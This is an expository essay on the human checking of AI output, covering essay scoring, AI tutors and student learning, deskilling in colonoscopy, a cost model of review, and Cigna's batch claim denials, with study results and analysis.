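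The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) gave the state's original argument for machine scoring, that it would produce results sooner. Crocker-Roberge, whose district found the fault, still thinks getting results faster helps schools plan. It also gives teachers more time to spot a strange score before the deadline, provided the state shows them the essays along with the results.

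Software is also consistent: an unchanged program gives the same essay the same score every time, and it doesn't mark more harshly after a run of good essays. Human markers vary, and a Texas official attributed the changed scores to differences in how people judge writing. Consistency is an advantage when the program scores correctly, but it also means that the program repeats a fault across many essays.

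Massachusetts DESE is keeping machine scoring in its revised English tests, with people checking "a percentage" of answers. The figures give the state a reasonable defence, since an error in one essay out of 540 may well be better than human markers would manage, but the software's average accuracy doesn't excuse leaving a teacher to discover that a zero should have been a six. The state could have a person read every zero that the software gives to an essay of ordinary length. That would add little work and would have caught the Lowell essay before the school saw the score.

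### Noticing a wrong score without acting on it

Comparing two scores helps only if people can recognise a bad one. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel*, using ratings of teaching videos instead of essays. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They told participants to verify the ratings but not that any were deliberately false.

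The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI's accurate ratings. They caught 51% of the errors that made a rating too high and 40% of those that made it too low. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were off by four points, the full length of the scale. The experts did better than the physicians did with AI-drafted messages, but still poorly for people who had just watched the video and written down their own rating.

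The experts changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was sound. An expert who has already given a fair rating should keep it when the AI offers a bad one, so the low rate of change need not mean stubbornness. Only about one in six of the changes made in response to planted errors moved towards the false rating, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. Forming a view before seeing the AI's rating seems to have protected these experts well.

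The experts could rate essays correctly and still leave the AI's wrong ratings on file, because correcting those ratings wasn't part of the task. The same can happen in an exam office if scorers record their own marks and nobody is responsible for resolving differences from the AI's. A simple rule would be to send an essay to a third reader if the two marks differ by, say, three points or more, and to withhold scores for any question with a cluster of such gaps.

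Human agreement is also an unreliable standard, since the experts' first ratings agreed only moderately with one another. All twelve accepted a biology video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and the AI caught the mistake. When the experts could see the AI's unaltered ratings, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Rating the videos a second time may account for some of the improvement, which was smaller when the researchers measured it against a standard that didn't draw on the AI's comments.

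### More feedback, but no time saved

Supporters of machine marking often hope that teachers will spend the time it saves on their students. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, offer some encouragement. They found that AI led to more human attention, though it saved no time. They studied 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in an advanced Princeton machine learning course where written feedback was optional and assistants had rarely given it.

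The assistants graded each answer themselves. For about half of the answers, chosen at random, software then showed them a draft comment that they could edit, send or ignore. The share of answers that received feedback was 10.8 percentage points higher when the assistants saw a draft, and the comments were longer. Students found these comments about as useful as those written without a draft, and expert evaluators generally preferred them because they were more specific.

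The assistants spent about ten and a half seconds longer on the feedback step when they had a draft. If all of that time went into the additional comments, each additional comment took about a minute and a half. In interviews, assistants said that the drafts helped them start writing, put into words something they had already noticed, and check their reading of a student's answer. The draft came after the grade, so it could prompt the assistant to say more to the student without influencing the grade.

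The study covered only 11 assistants on one course, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The advantage of having a draft persisted, but the assistants' attention still declined as the semester went on. They gave less feedback, with or without drafts, and used fewer of the drafts.

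## Students and endoscopists who stop practising

If AI writes a pupil's essay or solves a maths problem, the pupil hands in good work but gets less practice, and the harm may not appear until an exam. Similarly, an experienced doctor who gets used to software that points out growths in the bowel may find fewer of them when the software is off.

### AI tutors in Turkish maths classes

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how generative AI affected the learning of nearly a thousand teenagers at a school in Turkey. The experiment covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three grades, according to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

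One group practised with GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions designed to protect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

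| Group | Practice grades, compared with control | Exam grades, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says he was surprised, because people don't generally run a study expecting the treatment to do harm.

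The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice grades, but they did no better in the exam than students with a textbook. Schools should therefore be wary of any AI tutor if the only evidence for it is work that students did while using it.

### What an exercise is for

Teachers set problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 because students learn by working them out. Unlike a clinic letter, which a family doctor needs whoever writes it, the answer has no use of its own. A student who copies the correct answer from a chatbot has therefore wasted the exercise. A reviewer would find no error, and a more accurate chatbot would not help.

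Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire an ability by attempting something, failing and revising. Nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, for example. If a tool does the attempting and revising for a learner, the learner may never acquire the skill, even though the finished work looks as good as an expert's.

Students can learn from a finished answer, especially after trying the problem themselves, which is why textbooks print worked solutions. How much a chatbot's answer harms learning depends on what the student does before and after seeing it, and a chatbot makes it very easy to do nothing.

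### Fraction problems after the chatbot disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, on AI help that was almost always right. In the first, 354 people in the United States worked through fraction problems online, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem with its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the correct answer immediately. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

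The table shows the share of problems that people solved once nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People who had had AI | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members.

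In the second experiment, the researchers gave 667 people a short test without AI at the start and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap remained statistically significant but shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up more easily. Participants could skip any problem and weren't penalised for wrong answers, so skipping was a fair sign that they had stopped trying. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fractions experiments are therefore weaker evidence of people giving up than of people solving fewer problems.

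How people used GPT-5 seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This fits the Turkish result, where a chatbot that gave hints did little harm. But people chose how to use GPT-5, and those who chose hints may have been more eager to learn. The 12% who reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, which suggests that they were more able or more motivated from the start. The earlier test showed no significant difference between these groups, but it had only three problems, all easy.

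The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, and payment didn't depend on correct answers. They show what people do just after losing a helper, when some may be annoyed. The Turkish exam is better evidence about learning, since it tested school material the students had spent whole sessions practising.

### A decade of maths study on one platform

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs that students outside an experiment use AI in this way. They examined 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an adaptive online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading a graph and moving parts of it on screen. A change in the platform or a weaker year group should affect both kinds of problem, whereas chatbots should mostly affect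 the word problems.

In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the time college students spent on a word problem fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. Time spent on the graph problems stayed stable.

College placement tests showed a similar pattern. Students who took them without supervision became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't become faster. This is strong evidence that many students use chatbots when unsupervised, and it is better evidence than surveys, which have found little change in cheating. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates that Rismanchian and colleagues cite, more than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

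The researchers also examined answers to test questions that the platform had assigned at random, because students who spend less time on a problem don't necessarily learn less. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. Students who would once have got 70% of the word problems right would now get about 64% right under supervision and about 81% without it. A university that relied on the unsupervised scores would have missed the decline and thought its students were getting better at word problems.

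The fall in supervised tests rests on only 6,698 answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the study-time data came from different students than the placement tests. They argue that no other explanation predicts both a fall under supervision and a rise without it, but perhaps two explanations together could. Students might have used chatbots to cheat in unsupervised tests, while weaker reading skills, for example, lowered their real ability to solve word problems. The randomised experiments make AI the more likely cause, because the researchers who ran them decided who had access to it.

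Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but the finding reflects poorly on the platform because it suggests that ALEKS can no longer measure what its students know. ALEKS uses students' answers to select what to teach next. If a chatbot supplied the answers, ALEKS records knowledge the student doesn't have and moves on to harder problems, which gives the student another reason to use the chatbot.

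Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems like the graph ones, which would cost less than supervising everyone. They concede that this may not work for long, because some AI agents can now operate a web browser.

### Offloading and surrender

Few teachers still worry about students using calculators in an algebra class. A student who uses one to multiply 7/8 by 5/6 has still decided what to multiply and why. This is cognitive offloading, which means handing a limited task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for the further step of adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

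A student can use the same chatbot to check some arithmetic, or paste in the whole problem and copy out the result. Which tasks are safe to offload depends on what the student is supposed to be learning. If a child can't yet multiply, even a calculator takes away the practice they need.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using short reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it, and did consult it on more than half of the problems. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They were also more confident, even after mistakes.

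Unlike Qazi's trial of wrong diagnoses, this experiment included people without AI. By the formula used for diagnostic advice, consulting this chatbot would raise the average score if fewer than about 62% of its answers were wrong. Accepting its answers with little thought is therefore a sensible way to get more problems right, but a poor way to learn how to solve them.

The scores alone don't prove that people surrendered, because someone who examined a wrong answer carefully and found it convincing would have scored as badly as someone who copied it. Still, in another experiment, paying people for each correct answer and telling them how they had done didn't eliminate the effect. People followed the chatbot more if they trusted AI, disliked effortful thinking or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. If the same is true in schools, the students who most need practice are the most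 likely to skip it.

People may hand over work to AI because it feels easier, even when it isn't quicker. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of people doing simple tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, with or without GPT-4o. Those with AI took about as long overall but reported less effort. A separate group, who only predicted how long the tasks would take, expected AI to save more than a minute on each. Clinicians who used AI drafts similarly felt less exhausted without always saving time, but a student's task was meant to take effort.

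Confidence makes the loss hard to notice. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) describes a team of students building software quickly for an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Software teams had this problem long before AI, so one story proves little, but it does show how a team can keep producing work for weeks after its members have stopped understanding it.

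### Human tutors who approved an AI tutor's messages

An AI tutor can leave most of the work to the student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Eedi runs an online maths platform. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted questions meant to help students find their own mistakes without revealing the answer. Seventeen experienced human tutors read every draft before the student saw it and could approve, edit or replace it.

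Students who got the first question in a unit wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM under a tutor's supervision. They then retried the question and later moved on to the next topic.

| Help received | Corrected the mistake | Solved the first problem on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
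| LearnLM with a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Performance on the next topic is the better test of learning, since students had to solve a new problem without help. Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Students with supervised AI probably did about as well as those with a human tutor, and perhaps better. The trial didn't test whether they still remembered the material months later.

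Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they changed only one or two characters, such as by deleting an emoji. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts, but they found these by reviewing the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced. Any error that a tutor missed would be among the other 2,691, so 0.1% is a minimum. The true rate may still be low, because LearnLM received an explanation of the student's likely misunderstanding with each question.

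Very few of the tutors' edits corrected facts. About 44% changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. One tutor described children who had found the answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM continued to "dig a little deeper". Another 20% or so changed the tone, for example by greeting a student the tutor had helped before. A reviewer employed only to catch factual errors would have approved most of these messages, and some students would probably have stopped trying.

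No group used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' edits improved learning. It also can't show how long tutors would keep supervising so carefully. When asked what was most useful about LearnLM, 82% of tutors chose the ability to support several students at once. If a school used this to give each tutor as many students as possible, tutors would have less time to read each message.

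Three of the five tutors interviewed said supervising LearnLM had taught them something about teaching. One used to try to identify a student's misunderstanding directly, but picked up the habit of asking what had led the student to the answer. Checking AI output can therefore build a skill, at least when the output is good and the person reads it closely.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Students may fail to acquire a skill, while experienced doctors can lose one they already have, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated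 with fewer later cancers and deaths.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software but still performed some colonoscopies without AI. They compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, about one in 17 patients examined without AI after the introduction had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

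It is far from certain that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, because nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The review mentions seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. For example, if the centres tended to use the new software for patients at higher risk, the patients left for ordinary colonoscopy would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, and the fall remained. But *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI was the cause, and that the paper now carries a correction restoring a variable missing from the analysis.

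The fall is also puzzlingly fast. Bauer notes that each doctor had performed more than two thousand colonoscopies, and it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A change in habit seems more likely. An earlier study found that doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when detection software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software's marks may search less actively even when it is off. Such a habit would harm patients just as much while it lasted, but it should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

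### Norwegian doctors who stopped using AI

If the problem is mainly habit, doctors' performance should recover after they stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway uses this measure instead of the adenoma rate because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

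| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, but the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so any effect on them may have worn off.

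Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors paid little attention to the software and so didn't become dependent on it. The software didn't help them find more polyps, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

The study can't rule out a smaller loss of skill. Given its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true detection rate after AI could have been as low as about 23% or as high as 31%. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, and the improvement expected from that could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often afterwards, five more often and two about as often.

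Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline after a hospital introduced the technology. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, while those with low rates didn't change significantly. Over three years, ordinary experience could have affected the result, as it may have in Norway.

On this evidence, deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven. The Polish study is still the most relevant to a hospital where only some rooms have AI, because its doctors worked in that situation. In a hospital that uses AI in every room, doctors may instead miss whatever the software doesn't mark, as in the eye-tracking experiment with mammograms.

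### How much practice keeps a skill

Bauer offers a simple model of how much work professionals need to do with full attention to keep their skill, drawing on earlier work by Singh and colleagues (2026). Let *h* be the share of cases that a professional works through with full engagement instead of merely approving the AI's output. In the model, people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. They gain skill at a rate of φ × π × *h*, where π is the AI's failure rate and φ is how much each failure teaches. They lose it at a rate of γ × (1 − *h*), where γ is the speed of erosion. Skill holds if the gain is at least as large as the loss:

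φπ*h* ≥ γ(1 − *h*), which gives *h* ≥ γ / (φπ + γ)

With φ at 1 and γ at 0.1, people need to engage fully in at least 50% of cases if the AI fails in 10% of cases. If the failure rate halves to 5%, the minimum rises to 67%. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. More reliable software gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they have to do more of the work deliberately to stay in practice.

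Bauer's minimum is 92% for radiology and 75% for software development. Bauer calibrated these figures rather than measuring them, taking the inputs from published studies where possible and otherwise from a rough judgement of which occupations should have higher values. The high erosion rate for radiology rests partly on the disputed Polish study, which was about colonoscopy. Halving that rate, or raising it by half, still gives a minimum between 85% and 94%.

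The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that only failures teach. Bauer also works out what happens if checking a correct output teaches a fraction κ as much as finding a failure. The minimum becomes

γ / (φ(κ + π(1 − κ)) + γ)

If κ is one half, the figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. The effect is even larger in the example with φ at 1 and γ at 0.1:

| AI failure rate | Only failures teach (κ = 0) | Correct output teaches a tenth as much | Correct output teaches half as much |
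|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| 5% | 67% | 41% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% |

The paradox nearly disappears in the last column, where a professional who carefully checks about one case in six keeps the skill almost regardless of how reliable the software is.

Bauer thinks that κ is close to zero and cites Dratsch's experiment, in which radiologists performed badly when shown wrong ratings. But Dratsch measured their accuracy while they could see those ratings, not what they learned from checking them. Three tutors' impressions that they learned from LearnLM's mostly sound drafts are weak evidence for a higher value. Bauer calls κ the most valuable quantity in the model to measure, and the table supports that, although people who sign without looking learn nothing whatever its value.

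The assumption is more accurate for people who mostly review AI output than for people who sometimes work without it. An endoscopist who turns the software off has to search the whole bowel, and gets practice whether or not the software would have missed anything. A regular session without AI may therefore preserve more skill than the formula implies.

The formula also leaves out how much the skill is worth. If software fails in 1% of cases, the strict version of the model requires people to work fully through 91% of cases to stay able to handle that 1%, which would use up most of the time the software saves. An organisation could reasonably let the skill decline where failures do little harm, but where they can kill, it might keep a few specialists who regularly work without AI and can take over when it fails.

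A hospital could measure directly whether its endoscopists are losing skill by turning the AI software off on randomly chosen days and comparing detection rates on those days over several years. Patients would probably lose little if their doctors were experienced, like those in Norway, who found no more polyps with AI than without it. The doctors would also get practice without AI.

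## How lost value and unchecked errors arise together

An endoscopist who works without AI for a day examines patients and also keeps in practice. People in the other cases were often doing two things at once too, and an organisation can easily overlook one of them when it decides whether the work is still worth paying for.

The table compares the seven cases. Where the patients were fictional, it names the people whom the same error would harm in practice.

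| Case | What people skipped | What got through | Who found it | Who bore the harm | What else the person contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Looking up and reading the cited cases | Invented cases, false accounts of real ones | Judges and opposing lawyers | Clients, the other side, the lawyers themselves | Knowing the law well enough to spot exceptions |
| Court orders | Comparing the draft with the case file and the cited cases | Invented parties, quotations and decisions | The losing side, appeals judges | The parties to the case | Working out the reasons for the decision |
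| Clinical notes and messages | Comparing the draft with the record or conversation | Wrongly expanded abbreviations, omissions, missed emergencies | Researchers | Patients | Deciding what matters about the patient |
| Diagnosis | Forming a view independent of the AI's | Wrong diagnoses | Researchers, who had planted many of them | Patients | Facts from the history and examination |
| Mammograms | Most second readings | No measured increase in missed cancers | Doctors, over two years of follow-up | Nobody, as far as the trial could measure | Little besides finding cancers |
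| Essay scoring | Reading most of the essays | Wrong scores | A teacher | Pupils | Scores that staff can use to correct the software |
| Students and endoscopists | Solving the problem, searching the bowel unaided | Few errors at the time, worse results later without AI (disputed for endoscopists) | Researchers | Students, possibly patients | Their own skill |

In the court and school cases, most of the people who found the errors worked outside the organisation that had skipped the check. They had less information than the person who should have checked, and the judge in *Withers* had to do the check herself.

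The cases differ most in the last column. A second radiologist contributes little besides finding cancers and dismissing false alarms, which helps to explain why the Swedish trial could drop most second readings without measured harm. Students are at the other extreme. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5's answers were almost always right, so a reviewer would have had almost nothing to correct, but people still lost the practice.

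### The net gain from one check

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether a specialist should check an AI-drafted letter. With *e* and *c* again standing for the error rate and the catch rate, let *h* be the harm that an uncaught error does, *v* whatever the specialist's attention adds besides catching errors, and *k* the cost of the check. The net gain from checking is

*e* × *c* × *h* + *v* − *k*

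The first term is the harm that the check prevents. The central argument is that *c* and *v* come from the same attention. A specialist who compares the letter with the record may catch a wrong dose and, while thinking about the patient, also realise that the treatment isn't working. If the hospital stops spending *k* on the check, it loses both, even if it stopped only because errors had become rare.

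Suppose 4% of draft letters contain an error, the specialist catches half of the errors, and each missed error does $1,000 of harm. Checking a letter costs $10 and adds $5 of value in other ways. The check prevents $20 of harm on average, so the net gain is $20 + $5 − $10 = $15 a letter. If better software lowers the error rate to 0.5%, the check prevents only $2.50 of harm and loses $2.50 a letter. The hospital should then stop checking every letter, so this argument doesn't justify reviewing everything forever.

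The check breaks even when *e* equals (*k* − *v*) / (*c* × *h*), which is 1% here. A manager who leaves out *v*, because no error statistic includes it, calculates a break-even rate of 2%. This manager will end a worthwhile check whenever the error rate is between 1% and 2%. At 1.5%, for example, the manager calculates a loss of $2.50 a letter, but the check actually gains $2.50 a letter.

Hospitals are more likely to shorten the specialist's check than to abolish it. On the search curve in Lijo's model, a check that costs $2 instead of $10 catches about 13% of errors instead of 50%. It also leaves little time to think about the patient, so *v* may fall to zero. The hospital saves $8 a letter, but at the 4% error rate the net gain drops from $15 to about $3. Signing without comparing anything is worse, because *c* and *v* are both zero and the signature still takes a few seconds.

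Sometimes an organisation can separate *c* from *v*. Citation software catches invented cases without anyone reading them, so the lawyer can spend that time studying the real ones. A judge who writes down conclusions before opening a clerk's draft has done the thinking, even if nobody then checks the draft well. The argument applies only to the extent that nobody has separated the two.

A bigger weakness is that *v* is hard to measure. Anyone who wants to keep a check can choose a *v* large enough to justify it, and the $5 here is invented. But part of *v* can be measured. The human tutors who supervised LearnLM mostly changed the pace and tone of its messages, so counting only corrected facts would miss most of what they did. A school could leave those edits out of a random share of conversations and compare what the students learned.

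### When somebody else bears the harm

The answer depends heavily on how much harm an error does, and on how much of that harm the organisation counts.

| Error rate | Harm counted per error | Net result per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,000 | Gain of $15 |
| 0.5% | $1,000 | Loss of $2.50 |
| 0.5% | $10,000 | Gain of $20 |
| 4% | $100, the hospital's share | Loss of $3 |

In the last row, the patient bears nine-tenths of the $1,000. The check still gains $15 overall, but the hospital loses money on it. If the patient also receives the $5 of other value, the hospital's loss grows to $8. Fines and lawsuits shift some of the cost of the harm back to the organisation, but only when somebody notices the error and can prove it.

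Health insurers are an extreme case, because a wrongly denied claim can save the insurer money. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, signed denials in batches. Cigna used PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it acceptable. When the two don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial. PxDx is more than a decade old and much simpler than the AI in the other cases. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

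According to internal records that ProPublica examined, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken about 25,000 hours.

The savings came from a very low *k*. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Once denials cost almost nothing, Cigna could refuse claims that it used to pay. A company presentation forecast that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test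 even though the presentation also forecast a "negative customer experience".

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If it wrongly denies a $350 claim and pays whenever a patient appeals, the error costs it $17.50 on average, ignoring the cost of handling appeals. If a doctor caught the error, Cigna would pay the full $350 plus the cost of the doctor's time. The insurer therefore has a financial incentive not to check. Cigna also administers plans for other organisations, so some of the savings may go to them.

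Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test after Cigna denied his claim, even though the test had found a deficiency. The doctor who signed the denial had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. It took a reviewer from outside the insurer to overturn the decision, seven months after the test.

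Cigna's incentives may also have affected doctors who did read the files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases for the company for nearly 15 years. She said she found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day said her managers told her to work faster.

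### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the 2023 reporting "biased and incomplete". It says it built PxDx to speed up payment of routine claims, and that reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their positions, contains a fuller defence. In it, Cigna says its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds. It also says its letters include the reasons for the denial and how to appeal, and that under most of its contracts, patients who saw in-network doctors should not have had to pay the bill.

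Part of this defence is reasonable. If a coverage policy settles whether a plan pays for a test, matching codes is like looking up a citation, and a doctor would add little. But then the doctor's signature also adds little, and it gives patients the impression that a doctor has considered their case. The denial of van Terheyden's claim also suggests that the codes don't always settle whether a test should be covered.

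The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023 as a proposed class action. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) ended the claims for unpaid benefits and left three of the six named plaintiffs in the case. He let those three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and let two of them also sue under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quotes his objection to a reading of the plan under which "a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the complaint was legally sufficient, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

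One of the three plaintiffs left the case in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the remaining plaintiffs to ask for class status. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

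### People with AI often do worse than AI alone

The net-gain formula overstates the benefit of review because it leaves out cases where a reviewer turns a right answer into a wrong one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

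The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
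| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Researchers have suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for overruling the AI's judgment.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments used AI that is now old and simple. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the loss did not appear in the 2022–23 studies alone, but it has reappeared since. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and the researchers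 checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, the pattern held in a largely new set of experiments.

People may do worse partly because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a blood test raises the chance of a disease from 10% to 50%, because the result is nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. The AI has seen the same test and recommends treatment. A doctor who treats the recommendation as new evidence of equal strength will put the chance at 90%, although it adds no new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. In its model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the harm from misusing it. The person and the AI together can do better than either alone if their information overlaps little, but if it overlaps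 almost entirely, one of them alone is always the best choice. The model also predicts that AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

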